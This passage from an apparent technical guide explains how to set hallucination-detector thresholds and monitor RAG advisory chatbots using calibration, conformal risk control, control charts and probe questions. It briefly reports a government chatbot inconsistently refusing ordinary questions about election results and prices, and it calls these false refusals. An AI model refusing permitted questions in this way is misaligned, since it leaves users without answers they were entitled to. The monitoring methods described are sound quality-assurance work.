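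The harm should include users' losses as well as the operator's. A tax office that counted only its own losses would set *h* close to zero for an error that leaves a taxpayer with a penalty, and under the rule it would then flag almost nothing.

### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost rule needs a probability, but a detector's raw score usually isn't one. A score is calibrated if it matches the error rate, so that about 2% of answers scored 0.02 are wrong. Researchers often measure calibration by sorting answers into bands by score and comparing each band's average score with the share of its answers that are wrong. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band, is the expected calibration error.

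Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, measured this gap for the confidence that language models state in their own answers. On 1,953 benchmark answers it was 0.299, or about 30 percentage points. A standard correction called Platt scaling reduced it to 0.034. Platt scaling uses labelled answers to fit two numbers, *a* and *b*, in the formula

probability of error = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* × score + *b*)))

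The correction needs fairly few labels when errors are common. Hayes and colleagues also built a small model that estimates whether another model's answer is right. On answers from four models it had not seen in training, its calibration error was between 0.21 and 0.30. Correcting its scores with 100 labelled answers reduced this to between 0.05 and 0.08. But they chose benchmarks on which models often fail. In the hypothetical service, 100 random answers would contain only about three serious errors, far too few to fit the curve well.

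Calibration doesn't make a detector better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling left the AUROC of the stated confidence at 0.610, because it changes the scores without changing their order. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the questions on one benchmark correctly, but its confidence had an AUROC of only 0.509. In the extreme case, a detector that gave every answer in the hypothetical service a score of 3% would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help identify the wrong answers. Under the cost rule, it would flag all 10,000 answers if the harm were £200, and none if it were £10.

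A low average calibration error can also hide poor calibration near the threshold. An error of 5 percentage points is tolerable around a threshold of 40%, but it is larger than a threshold of 2%. For high-harm questions, an operator should take several hundred answers with scores close to 2% and count how many are wrong. Even with 500 such answers, finding 10 errors would leave a 95% confidence interval for the error rate of about 1% to 3.7%.

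Without labeled answers, an operator may not know whether a higher score means an answer is more likely to be wrong. *HalluScan* tested six detection methods on answers from small open models, and three tended to give correct answers higher error scores than wrong ones. An operator using one of these three to flag the highest-scoring answers would have sent reviewers the answers more likely to be correct.

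### Different thresholds for different topics

A wrong deadline for a benefit claim usually does more harm than wrong library opening hours, so a rule that weighs the harm from errors sets different thresholds for the two topics. The same score can also indicate different probabilities of hallucination, because hallucinations are more common in some topics than in others. Across HalluScan's three subject areas, the share of answers with hallucinations varied by a factor of 37.

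The three topics in the earlier stratified audit had error rates of 8%, 3% and 1%. If the detector's recall and false-flag rate were the same in each, its flags would have very different precision:

| Topic | Error rate | Precision of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility and deadlines | 8% | 58% |
| Forms and payments | 3% | 33% |
| Offices and opening hours | 1% | 14% |

If an error about opening hours costs a user £10, reviewing every flag on that topic would cost more than it saved. The operator could raise the threshold there and spend the review time on eligibility, where flags are more often right and errors cost more. Calibrating the scores separately for each topic accounts for different base rates, and the cost rule then adjusts the threshold for the harm an error would cause.

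Developers commonly ignore both when choosing thresholds. Parchiev and colleagues set theirs to maximise F1 on their training data. *HALT-RAG* (2025), a calibrated hallucination detector, also maximises F1, but requires a minimum precision and has a separate threshold for each task, ranging from 0.377 for summaries to 0.421 for dialogue. F1 for a detector equals twice the number of errors caught, divided by the number of flags plus the number of errors. Flagging one more answer adds an average of 2*q* to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if *q* is more than half the current F1. A calibrated detector whose best F1 is 0.5 would therefore flag any answer with more than a 25% chance of being wrong, whether a missed error costs £10 or £200.

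### Limiting the share of errors missed

Some harms, such as an overdose, are hard to price. An operator may prefer to set a maximum share of errors that the detector can miss. Conformal risk control, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, turns such a limit into a threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to missed errors in language models' output. For an advisory service, the steps would be:

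1. People find and label *n* seriously wrong answers from live traffic.
2. The detector scores them.
3. For each possible threshold, software counts how many of the *n* answers would go unflagged and divides by *n*. This is the observed miss rate.
4. The operator chooses the loosest threshold, meaning the one that flags the fewest answers, for which

(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × observed miss rate + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ target

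With 500 labelled errors and a target of 1%, the detector can miss at most four. Four misses give (500/501) × (4/500) + 1/501, which is 5/501, or just under 1%. A fifth miss would raise the total to 6/501, or 1.2%.

The second term counts the next wrong answer as one the detector misses. This makes the method cautious when the sample is small and sets a minimum sample size. Even with no misses in the sample, 1 / (*n* + 1) must not exceed the target, so a 1% target requires at least 99 labelled errors. With fewer, a monitor would have to flag every answer. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses the same method to decide when a model should answer a question, and below the minimum the model declines every question.

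At a base rate of 3%, reviewers would have to grade about 16,700 random answers to find 500 serious errors. An operator could instead apply the formula to 500 random answers of any quality and count a miss whenever an answer is both wrong and unflagged. This requires far less grading, but a 1% limit then allows 1% of all answers to be wrong and unflagged, or 100 a day in the hypothetical service. The service's detector already does better than that, missing 60 a day. With only wrong answers in the sample, a 1% limit would allow about three misses a day. An operator that advertises a "1% guarantee" should say which limit it means.

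The guarantee also holds only on average over the samples an operator might draw. With 500 errors and four misses allowed, about 44% of samples would produce a threshold whose true miss rate is above 1%, usually slightly. Schirmer and colleagues describe a stricter version that keeps the miss rate within the target for, say, 95% of samples. That version would allow one miss in 500 errors instead of four, by an exact binomial calculation.

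Neither version limits how many good answers the detector flags. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) calibrated a detector to catch 95% of hallucinations, scoring answers mainly by how similar their text was to their sources. On the RAGTruth dataset, it caught 94.5% of hallucinations but wrongly flagged 88% of the good answers. On another dataset, HaluEval, it flagged every good answer. A weak detector can always meet a strict limit on missed hallucinations by flagging nearly everything, so an operator should check the false-flag rate before accepting the threshold.

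### When future traffic differs from the sample

Conformal risk control assumes exchangeability, meaning that the labelled answers and the future ones are as alike as if someone had shuffled them together and split them at random. Live services break this assumption in several ways.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Sinha's detector flagged no good answers when the errors were made by swapping answers between questions. A threshold set on such errors would carry a valid guarantee only for swapped answers, not for the errors that users actually receive.

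A threshold can also fail when the questions get harder. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) set a threshold on simple arithmetic to keep the risk of an undetected error in part of a model's reasoning to 5%. With that threshold, the risk on mathematical word problems was 14.8%. In *Pause and Reflect*, moving from an easier set of questions to a harder one raised some models' error rates to several times the target. Recalibrating with 25 labelled questions from the new set brought the error rates back under control, but the models then answered fewer questions. By the formula, 25 labels can support a target no lower than about 4%, so a service with a 1% target would need many more.

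The guarantee can fail even when the questions and the model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over its options. Eight small models answered each multiple-choice question with a set of options that was supposed to contain the right answer 90% of the time. When the settings were the same for calibration and use, the sets contained it 90.2% of the time. When the settings differed, the average was 63.9% and the worst case 50.8%.

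These were multiple-choice tests, and the effect was mild in some other combinations of model and dataset. But an operator that rents its judge from another company may never learn that such a setting has changed. An operator that runs its own judge and has to switch between settings can calibrate a threshold for each one and always use the most cautious threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this keeps the guarantee for every calibrated setting, but it also flags more answers.

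RAG systems have the same weakness. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated a filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims from other models. The share of filtered answers with no false claims could then fall below the target, especially in mathematics.

Finally, a limit that holds overall may not hold for every topic. The operator can make it hold for each topic by defining the topics in advance and calibrating them separately, but a 1% target then requires at least 99 labelled errors per topic.

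### Flagging an answer while the model is writing it

When a chatbot shows its answers word by word, a check on the finished text comes too late. In July 2026, Schirmer and colleagues compared four monitors that read a model's output as it appears. After each step, a separate model called a verifier estimates the probability that the output is still correct or harmless.

Two of the monitors flag the output as soon as this probability falls below a fixed threshold. One sets the threshold by conformal risk control and the other by the stricter version. The remaining two are forms of e-valuator, a sequential hypothesis test. It divides the likelihood of the whole series of scores so far for a bad output by the likelihood for a good one, and flags the output when this ratio is high enough.

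The researchers tested the monitors on two collections of harmful conversations and on mathematics problems, of which Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% and Mistral-7B solved 26%. They set each monitor to keep false flags below a chosen rate and ran the mathematics test ten times. Both fixed thresholds stayed within the limit, but one form of e-valuator exceeded it on Mistral's solutions when the limit was 5% or 10%. On mathematics, the e-valuators caught more of the wrong solutions, but the fixed thresholds raised their flags much earlier, about halfway through a solution, which matters when a user is already reading the answer.

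A single threshold probably did well because it requires estimating only one number from the labelled data, whereas an e-valuator needs a separate statistical model for every step. One very bad step can also trigger a flag, and one bad step is often enough to make a solution wrong.

The quality of the verifier made more difference than the choice of monitor. A verifier trained for the task helped catch nearly all harmful outputs in one collection, while a general-purpose one helped catch fewer than 80% in the other. In mathematics, when the monitors wrongly flagged about 30% of correct solutions, they caught over 90% of wrong solutions using the verifier but only about 50% using the probabilities the writing model gave to its own words. At a 30% false-flag rate, the hypothetical service would wrongly flag 2,910 good answers a day.

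The comparison is also limited as a guide for an advisory service because it included no advice based on retrieved documents. A fixed threshold also doesn't account for any tendency of scores to change with answer length. When the researchers capped missed errors instead of false flags, the thresholds stayed within the cap, but strict caps caused many false flags, and more for Claude than for Mistral.

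### Errors caught and answers sent to review

Dang, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering*, measured how much human review it takes to catch an LLM judge's mistakes. They generated 300 questions and reference answers from 50 Vietnamese news articles and asked a RAG chatbot the questions. The judge compared each reply with the reference in steps, up to a set limit, and gave its confidence at each step. Software multiplied the confidence scores and sent the case to a person if the product was below a threshold.

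In one case, the reference answer described 2,584 silver coins and gave their dates, but the chatbot said only that the treasure included silver coins. The judge's confidence was 0.7 about the material, and 0.5 and 0.3 about the missing details. These multiply to about 0.1, so the case went to a person. The human annotators also disagreed about whether the reply was good enough.

With a threshold of 0.4 and up to five steps, the results depended heavily on the judge:

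| Judge | Judge's mistakes sent to review | All cases sent to review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Over 90% | Under 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | About 60% | About 45% |

The mistakes here are the judge's wrong labels, not the chatbot's wrong answers. With up to three steps, GPT-4o mini correctly labelled all 30 of the chatbot's false answers, and nearly all its mistakes were good answers that it marked down. A high catch rate in this study can therefore mean that people corrected the labels on many good answers, and doesn't show that they found many bad ones.

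Dang and colleagues also picked the threshold by hand and report results on the same 300 cases, so the threshold may work less well on new ones. Multiplying the confidences penalises long reasoning, so an answer with five steps at 0.83 each scores 0.39 and goes to review, while an answer with a single step at 0.5 passes. The judge needs a reference answer, which most live questions don't have. If a live service sent 30% of its answers to review, 10,000 answers a day would mean 3,000 reviews, about four times the number the hypothetical detector flags.

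### What to do with a flagged answer

If the detector runs before the user sees the answer, a flag can trigger any of these actions:

| Action | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | An error could do serious harm and no quick repair exists | A false flag becomes a false refusal |
| Regenerate it | The passages contain the answer but the model misused them | A new error gets past the detector |
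| Remove the flagged segment | The rest of the answer makes sense without it | The removal takes out a condition the user needs |
| Give a partial answer | The sources cover only part of the question | The user overlooks what is missing |
| Refer the user to a person | The stakes are high, or the answer depends on the user's circumstances | The user waits, or gives up |

If the user has already received the answer, the operator can only correct it, contact the user where possible, and fix the cause. Review then prevents less harm, so the threshold at which it is worthwhile is higher.

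Withholding every flagged answer in the hypothetical service would stop 240 serious errors a day and deny 485 people a good answer. The same cost rule applies, with the cost of withholding in place of the cost of a review. If going without an answer costs a user £10 in time and a wrong answer costs £200, the operator should withhold answers with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

Regenerating an answer until it passes gives the detector more chances to miss an error. If the model gets a question wrong every time and the detector has an independent 80% chance of catching each attempt, a wrong answer gets through 20% of the time with one attempt, 36% with up to two and 49% with up to three. A sensible limit is one retry, with the flagged words and the relevant passage in the new prompt, followed by a refusal or a referral if the second answer is also flagged.

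If a flagged segment gives the wrong grant deadline, deleting it leaves the homeowner with no deadline, so the answer should quote or link to the line that gives the correct one. Deleting "unless you have savings over the limit" because its figure is wrong could make the rest of the answer false. In the filtering tests by Chen and colleagues, strict targets left many answers with no claims, and an empty answer scores as perfectly factual on the usual measure. An operator that removes segments automatically should count the empty answers and check how complete the rest are.

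A partial answer should first state what is missing. For example, a chatbot should tell a pensioner that the winter fuel payment depends on total income before it gives the income threshold.

### Relevance thresholds, grounding thresholds and vendor defaults

Relevance and grounding need separate thresholds, because averaging the two scores would let a highly relevant answer pass with an invented fee. The grounding threshold should generally be more cautious, since users can often tell when an answer misses the question but usually can't tell when a figure has no source. Low relevance calls for a new search or a clarifying question, while low grounding calls for one of the actions above. Correct refusals and requests for clarification should be exempt from the relevance threshold because they tend to score low.

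Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing company, sells a check with separate thresholds for grounding and relevance. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives an example of a grounded but irrelevant answer, in which a bank customer asks about charges for a checking account and gets the late payment charge for a credit card. In this product, a higher score means a better answer, and the software can block responses that score below a threshold or only report them. Reporting first lets an operator see which responses a threshold would block before it affects users.

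AWS calls a threshold of 0.7 "a reasonable starting point" for conversational uses of one version of the check. A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of such answers are right, or that the check catches 70% of errors. AWS tells customers to test their thresholds on their own data when they change versions, because the two versions can score the same response differently. A settings update that leaves out the version also resets the check to the older one, so the same 0.7 threshold could then flag different answers. If any part of a long response is relevant, the check treats the whole response as relevant, so it won't catch much padding.

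A detector can also behave differently in a service it wasn't designed for. *HalluDetect* (2025) tested LettuceDetect and another ready-made detector on a legal advice chatbot. The detectors caught 97% and 98% of hallucinations, but only 31% and 28% of their flags were right. The chatbot often asked questions or made common-sense suggestions, such as that a doctor should have given the correct medicine, and the detectors flagged these as hallucinations. The paper's own detector, which filters out such remarks, caught 81% of hallucinations with one model and 94% with another, and 55% of its flags were right with both.

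An operator needs to test a vendor's default threshold on its own chatbot's answers, as it would any other threshold. The vendor chose the default without knowing the operator's error rate, topics, review costs or the harm its errors can do, so the default is not evidence of safety.

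## Detecting that the service has got worse

A chatbot's measured error rate can rise for several reasons, which need different remedies:

- New questions: users start asking about harder subjects. Suppose the hypothetical service gets 4,000 questions a day about eligibility and deadlines instead of 2,000, and 3,000 about offices instead of 5,000. Its error rate rises from 3% to 4.4%, although the chatbot is no worse on any topic.
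- Changed documents: a department rewrites a page, or a rebuilt index changes which passages the search finds.
- A new model or prompt: the operator switches models or edits the instructions, or a vendor alters a model that the operator rents.
- A changed detector: the answers are as good as before, but the detector flags more of them.

The daily figure varies by chance even when nothing has changed, so the operator needs a rule for how large a rise should trigger an alarm.

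### Control charts for the daily audit

A control chart plots a measurement over time, with limits that chance alone would rarely cross. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced it in the 1920s for factory production. Suppose reviewers at the hypothetical service audit 200 random answers a day. At an error rate of 3%, they find an average of six serious errors. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the average:

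upper limit = *np* + 3 × √(*np*(1 − *p*))

Here *n* is the number of answers audited and *p* is the normal error rate. The limit is 6 + 3 × 2.4, or about 13, so 14 or more errors cause an alarm. That happens by chance alone about once in 320 days.

If the error rate doubles to 6%, reviewers find an average of 12 errors a day, which is still under the limit. The chance of an alarm on any one day is about 31%, and the average wait for one is just over three days. In that time the service gives roughly 950 seriously wrong answers beyond the usual number. If the rate rises only to 4%, the chance of an alarm is about 3% a day and the average wait is a month.

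The limit is only as reliable as the operator's estimate of the normal rate. If that rate is really 3.5%, the same limit produces a false alarm about every three months. Estimating the rate to within half a percentage point requires grading 4,500 answers, which takes about three weeks at 200 answers a day.

Real counts also vary more than the formula assumes, because weekend questions may differ from weekday ones and some reviewers are stricter than others. Comparing Mondays with Mondays and rotating reviewers both help. A long run of low counts is worth investigating too, since the reviewers may have become lenient.

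### Cumulative sum charts

A control chart of this kind treats each day separately, so it ignores a run of slightly bad days. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds them up. Each day the operator adds the errors found and subtracts a reference value set a little above the normal count. With a reference value of 8, the rule is

today's total = max(0, yesterday's total + errors found − 8)

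Each day, the running total changes by the number of errors minus 8, but it never falls below zero. An ordinary day with six errors therefore lowers it by up to 2. Suppose the total starts at zero, the operator sets the alarm at a total of 8, and reviewers find 9, 12, 10 and 11 errors on four successive days. The totals are 1, 5, 7 and 10, so the alarm goes off on the fourth day, although no single day reached 14 errors.

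These are the average waits for an alarm under each rule, starting from a total of zero:

| True error rate | Control chart | CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (false alarm) | 320 days | 390 days |
| 4% | 32 days | 15 days |
| 6% | 3.2 days | 2.6 days |

The CUSUM chart halves the time needed to detect a small rise but saves less than a day when the rate doubles. It also gives a rough start date for the rise, which probably began soon after the total was last at zero. The operator can compare that date with its record of releases and document changes.

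### Alarms from the flag rate

The detector scores all 10,000 answers, so its flag rate is much steadier than a count from 200 answers. Normally it flags 7.25% of answers, or 725 a day, and the alarm limit is three standard deviations above that, at about 803. If the error rate doubles to 6%, the flag rate rises to 9.5%, or about 950 flags a day, which will almost certainly trigger the alarm on the first day. Even a rise to 4% has nearly an even chance of triggering it that day.

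However, a flag rate of 9.5% doesn't show that the chatbot is worse. The detector would also flag 9.5% of answers if the error rate stayed at 3% and its false-flag rate rose from 5% to about 7.3%, perhaps because a vendor had updated the detector's underlying model. The flag rate could also stay at 7.25% while the chatbot got worse, if the error rate doubled and the detector's recall fell from 80% to about 43%. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a new chatbot model with fewer but subtler errors could lower recall in this way.

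The operator can quickly tell a worse chatbot from an oversensitive detector by grading 100 of the day's flagged answers. Normally about 33 of them are seriously wrong. If the chatbot's error rate has doubled, about 51 are, and if the detector has started flagging more good answers, about 25 are. The operator can also rerun the detector on old answers that people have already graded. If its flags differ from last time, the detector has changed.

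A steady flag rate would not have prompted either check, so the random audit has to continue even when the rate looks stable.

### Looking repeatedly at the same data

Suppose an operator releases a new prompt and wants to know whether it has made the answers worse. Every evening, the operator runs an ordinary significance test at the 5% level on all the audit results so far. The chance of a false alarm is 5% if the operator tests only once, at a time chosen in advance. With five equally spaced tests as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, and with twenty it is about 25%. An operator that keeps testing will eventually find a "significant" rise in errors even if the service hasn't changed.

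A sequential test allows for this. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic version during the Second World War, and the e-valuator monitors that Schirmer and colleagues tested on single outputs use the same idea. The operator compares how likely the results are under two error rates, here 6% and 3%. The ratio starts at 1. Each seriously wrong answer multiplies it by 0.06/0.03, or 2, and each good answer multiplies it by 0.94/0.97, or about 0.969:

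ratio = 2^(wrong answers) × 0.969^(good answers)

A day with six errors in 200 multiplies the ratio by about 0.14, and a day with 12 multiplies it by about 11. Two days with 12 errors each would take it to about 120. The operator raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 20. If the true error rate is 3% or less, the chance that it ever gets that high is at most 5% (1/20), however often anyone checks.

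The test works well for a question with a clear starting date, such as whether the service has got worse since Tuesday's release. It works poorly as a permanent monitor because after a month of ordinary days the ratio is close to zero, and a later rise in errors would take weeks to bring it back up. A CUSUM chart avoids this because its total can't fall below zero, but it will eventually produce a false alarm.

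### Fixed probe questions

A probe question is one that the operator asks the live service on a schedule, with the correct answer prepared in advance. The operator uses the same questions each time, so a change in the results can't come from a change in what users ask.

Teams already run test questions before a release, but running them every night can also catch changes the operator didn't make. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that hospitals may not know when a vendor has updated a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

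Some results will change even when the service has not. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* put 1,000 factual questions to each of several systems three times, and roughly 1–3% of the outcomes changed between repeats. In a set of 500 probes, that would be 5 to 15 changes. The operator should compare two runs question by question. If 12 answers have changed from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right, that is probably noise. If 25 have changed from right to wrong and only 3 from wrong to right, something has probably changed.

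Together with the audit and the old graded answers, probes help to narrow down the cause:

| What changed | Audit of live answers | Probes, graded by people | Detector rerun on old answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | More errors | Same | Same |
| Documents | More errors | More errors, if the probes cover the changed pages | Same |
| Model or prompt | More errors | More errors, if the probes cover the weakness | Same |
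| Detector | Same | Same | Different flags |

To tell whether a decline comes from the documents or from the model and prompt, the operator can run the probes on the old index with the new model and prompt, then on the new index with the old model and prompt. This works only if the operator has kept the old versions.

Probes go out of date. Developers may also tune the chatbot until it passes the probes without improving on anything else. Keeping some probes hidden from the developers reduces that risk. Adding recent user questions helps keep the probes current, but the old and new sets need to overlap for a while so that results can be compared.

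### Planted questions with no answer in the documents

Some probes should have no answer in the document collection, so the right response is to decline. These probes test whether the chatbot fills gaps with what its model learned in training.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* tested three commercial RAG products this way in August 2026. The researchers collected one web document for each of their 1,000 questions and gave all three products the same collection. When they checked it, 18 of the documents turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers had not planned these gaps, but they kept them as a test. With three repeats, each product had 54 chances to answer a question it should have declined:

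| Product | Unanswerable questions answered | Of those, factually correct | Accuracy on all questions it chose to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 | 97.5% |
| OpenAI | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 | 98.0% |
| Gemini | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 | 97.0% |

An operator that compared the products on accuracy alone would have had little hint that one of them almost never declined. Gemini's 20 wrong answers are the greater danger, but its 33 correct answers are also ungrounded, and the model would have less relevant knowledge to draw on for questions about an operator's private documents.

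The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which had the lowest rate. They told OpenAI's and Gemini's products to decline when the documents lacked an answer, but later found that their own product had never received this instruction, so the prompts didn't favour CustomGPT.ai. Gemini ran on a Flash model, Google's faster and cheaper line, with minimal reasoning, so the result may not apply to Google's stronger models.

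The sample is also effectively smaller than 54, because a product tends to treat the same question the same way each time. Counted by question, CustomGPT.ai's result was 3 out of 18 and OpenAI's was 4, which is no real difference. Three out of 18 is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 41%. An operator needs many more than 18 planted questions to notice a change in this rate.

For a tax chatbot, some planted questions could be about real rules found only in manuals that the collection leaves out, to test whether the model answers from memory. Others could be about an invented allowance, to test whether it accepts a false premise. After each update to the documents, someone has to check that the answers are still missing from the collection, because otherwise the chatbot could be marked wrong for correctly using a new page. The operator should also label probes and planted questions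 in its log and exclude them from the figures for live traffic.

### A case in which new documents raised the error rate

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a chatbot for regulated advice that got worse without any change to its model. It answered 12,000 questions a day from 84,000 documents, and its operator rebuilt the document index weekly without retesting the chatbot. Over six weeks, three of the rebuilds raised the hallucination rate on a fixed set of 500 probe questions from 3.2% to 7.1%. The operator's written description of the system never changed. Staff sampled 50 answers a day, and experts audited the system by hand once a quarter.

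On 500 questions, a rate of 3.2% has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.0% to 5.1%, and a rate of 7.1% has one of about 5.2% to 9.7%. A rise from 3.2% to 7.1% is therefore unlikely to be chance.

It is less certain that the new documents caused the rise. Paul and Nandy also report that the operator edited the prompt three times over eight weeks. If those weeks overlapped with the six weeks of rebuilds, the edits may account for some of the rise. Running the probes again on the old index would have helped settle this, but Paul and Nandy report no such test. The chatbot also ran at a temperature of 0.7, so its answers would vary from run to run.

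The paper calls the system an enterprise deployment but doesn't name the operator, give the dates, or explain who or what graded the 500 answers. The final figure is also odd, because 7.1% of 500 is 35.5 answers. It might be an average of several runs, but the paper doesn't mention any. The case is believable, but it is weak evidence of how often rebuilds have this effect.

Paul and Nandy criticise the daily sample of 50 answers as far too small a share of traffic, at 0.4%, but its ability to detect a change depends on how many answers staff grade and hardly at all on their share of traffic. If staff had graded all 50 for hallucinations and plotted the results on a control chart, a rise in the hallucination rate from 3.2% to 7.1% would have had about a 14% chance of triggering an alarm on any one day. Pooling a week's 350 answers would have raised the chance to about 75% a week. Staff could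 probably have noticed the problem within a fortnight without grading more than 50 answers a day.

The paper's remedy is to test whenever something changes. Software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the document collection, and compares it with the one from the last assessment. A different hash means the documents have changed, and this check detected the first rebuild. Changes to the prompt, to added model components or to the general pattern of answers also trigger tests. The mildest signals lead to an automatic retest within four hours, and more serious ones also lead to a manual review within 48 hours.

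A hash changes even when someone only corrects a comma, so it can't show whether a change did any harm. GOV.UK Chat's index updates whenever a department publishes a page, so a full retest after every update would be impractical. A service like that could rerun only the probes that depend on the changed page after each update, and run the whole set every night.

### What outside tests can reveal

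People other than a chatbot's operator can also ask it the same questions repeatedly. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff graded the responses to 22 of the questions by hand, scoring factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, consistency, and fairness on civic topics.

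Many of the answers were accurate, but models sometimes presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. There were also a few clear inconsistencies, which a tester can find only by asking the same question more than once.

Outsiders may not be testing the product that the public uses. In a separate study, Full Fact sampled three Gemini models through Google's developer API because it couldn't tell which versions people were using. Google replied that those models were out of date and that the Gemini website gave correct answers about the same claims.

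In the first two days of America.gov's chatbot, outsiders could see its behaviour change but could explain little about why. The US government launched the service on 29 September 2026 to answer questions from official sources, using Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. The journalist Judd Legum reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (2026) that the chatbot answered a question about grocery prices with official statistics that morning, refused the question in the afternoon, and was answering similar ones again by evening.

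On the same day, the chatbot also answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election, citing federal assessments. On 30 September it declined the same question as political commentary but still answered one about inflation, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). At about 9:15 that morning, the chatbot refused to tell Axios reporter Avery Lotz who had won the election, Lotz reports in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (2026). It told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won, and by the time the article appeared, it was giving Lotz that answer too. Rewording the question also sometimes changed the response.

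These tests show that the chatbot's behaviour varied, but not why. Experts told Lotz that the question might be close to the boundary of what the models treat as political, so the outcome was random. Gemini and Grok might also handle it differently, or someone might have changed the instructions. America.gov stores some answers for up to two hours, so a user could get an old answer after a change. The White House said only that the site would continue to be updated.

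An operator could settle most of this from its log, if the log records the model, the prompt version and whether the answer came from storage. An outsider can at least space repeated questions more than two hours apart, because identical answers at shorter intervals may be copies of one stored answer.

Whether America.gov got worse also depends on its intended scope. If it was meant to answer questions about past elections and the official sources answer them, the refusals were false refusals. If the operator had decided to exclude those questions, the policy had changed, but refusing some users while answering others was still a fault.

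When America.gov launched, the doctor Céline Gounder asked it 37 questions on subjects such as autism and vaccines (*I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, 2026). Outsiders could track how its health answers change by asking the same questions after each major update and grading the answers the same way.

### Grouping results by topic or by capability

A rise in errors on one topic can be hard to detect in the overall error rate. Suppose the hypothetical service's error rate on eligibility and deadlines doubles from 8% to 16%, while the rates for other topics stay the same. The overall rate rises only from 3% to 4.6%. In a daily audit of 200 answers, about 40 concern eligibility and deadlines. A control chart for that topic has about an 18% chance of raising an alarm each day, compared with about 7% for the chart of all 200 answers.

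Language can affect a chatbot's accuracy as much as subject does. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six chatbots on new questions about the day's BBC news for 14 days in February 2026. The best chatbots answered more than nine in ten questions correctly overall. Average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the BBC's regional services, but 79.3% for the Hindi service.

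More charts mean more false alarms. If each of 20 topics has a chart that gives one false alarm a year, staff will investigate a false alarm about every two and a half weeks. The operator can reduce false alarms by setting wider limits on each chart, but real changes then take longer to detect.

Kellogg and colleagues propose grouping results by what the model has to do, such as summarising, translating or answering questions. In their example, a hospital uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task, but too rarely to stand out. When staff pool the results from all three tasks, they see that the omissions happen when the input is too long, and they fix the problem in all three by shortening it.

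The example is imaginary, and the paper has no data on whether the method finds problems sooner. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of capabilities, and that very high-risk uses will probably still need separate monitoring. But the same reasoning applies to an advisory chatbot. If a new model is worse at calculating percentages, it might add one error a week to each of a dozen topics. That increase would not be visible on any single topic's chart, but it might be visible on a chart of all answers that involve a calculation.

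Grouping by topic is better for finding a faulty document, because a wrong page affects the questions that depend on it, while grouping by capability is better for finding a fault in the model or prompt. Reviewers can do both by labelling each audited answer with its topic and the task involved. If staff have time for only one, topic is the safer choice for a public service, because the harm from an error depends mainly on the topic.

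### Responding to an alarm

Kellogg and colleagues recommend deciding, before any alarm goes off, who diagnoses the cause, who has to be told and who can take a model offline. They also suggest trying changes to the prompt, tools or document collection before changing the model itself.

If the rise in errors barely crosses the alarm threshold and no serious harm seems likely, the operator can grade a few hundred more answers the same day to see whether the rise is real. If errors have doubled, the hypothetical service gives 300 extra seriously wrong answers each day the operator waits, so a large rise after a recent release justifies acting before finding the cause.

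Rolling back means returning to the last version that worked. It suits faults that come from a new model or prompt, and the operator can do it before anyone understands the cause. It requires a saved copy of every part, and a vendor may have withdrawn the old model. Rolling back the document index is riskier because it also restores old rules. After a government budget, for example, restoring the previous index might fix the search but cause the chatbot to give everyone last year's tax thresholds.

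The operator should correct a page that is wrong, outdated or hard for the search to find, then delete any stored answers based on the old version and rerun the probes that depend on it. Staff can also use the log to identify users who received answers from the faulty page and contact them where possible.

Suspending a topic stops the harm from wrong answers while staff look for the cause. The chatbot declines questions on that topic and sends users to the official page or a phone line, but still answers questions on other topics. Suppose going without an eligibility answer costs a user £20 in time and a seriously wrong answer costs £200. If the chatbot gives 2,000 eligibility answers a day, suspending the topic costs £40,000 a day. If 8% of answers are seriously wrong, the normal rate, the errors cost £32,000 a day and the operator should keep the topic open. If the rate rises to 16%, they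 cost £64,000 a day and the operator should suspend it.

Suspending the chatbot works only if users have somewhere else to go. Kellogg and colleagues warn that staff who rely on a model can lose the skill to work without it, and recommend regular practice. A phone line that has lost most of its advisers since the chatbot launched may not be able to handle 2,000 more callers a day.

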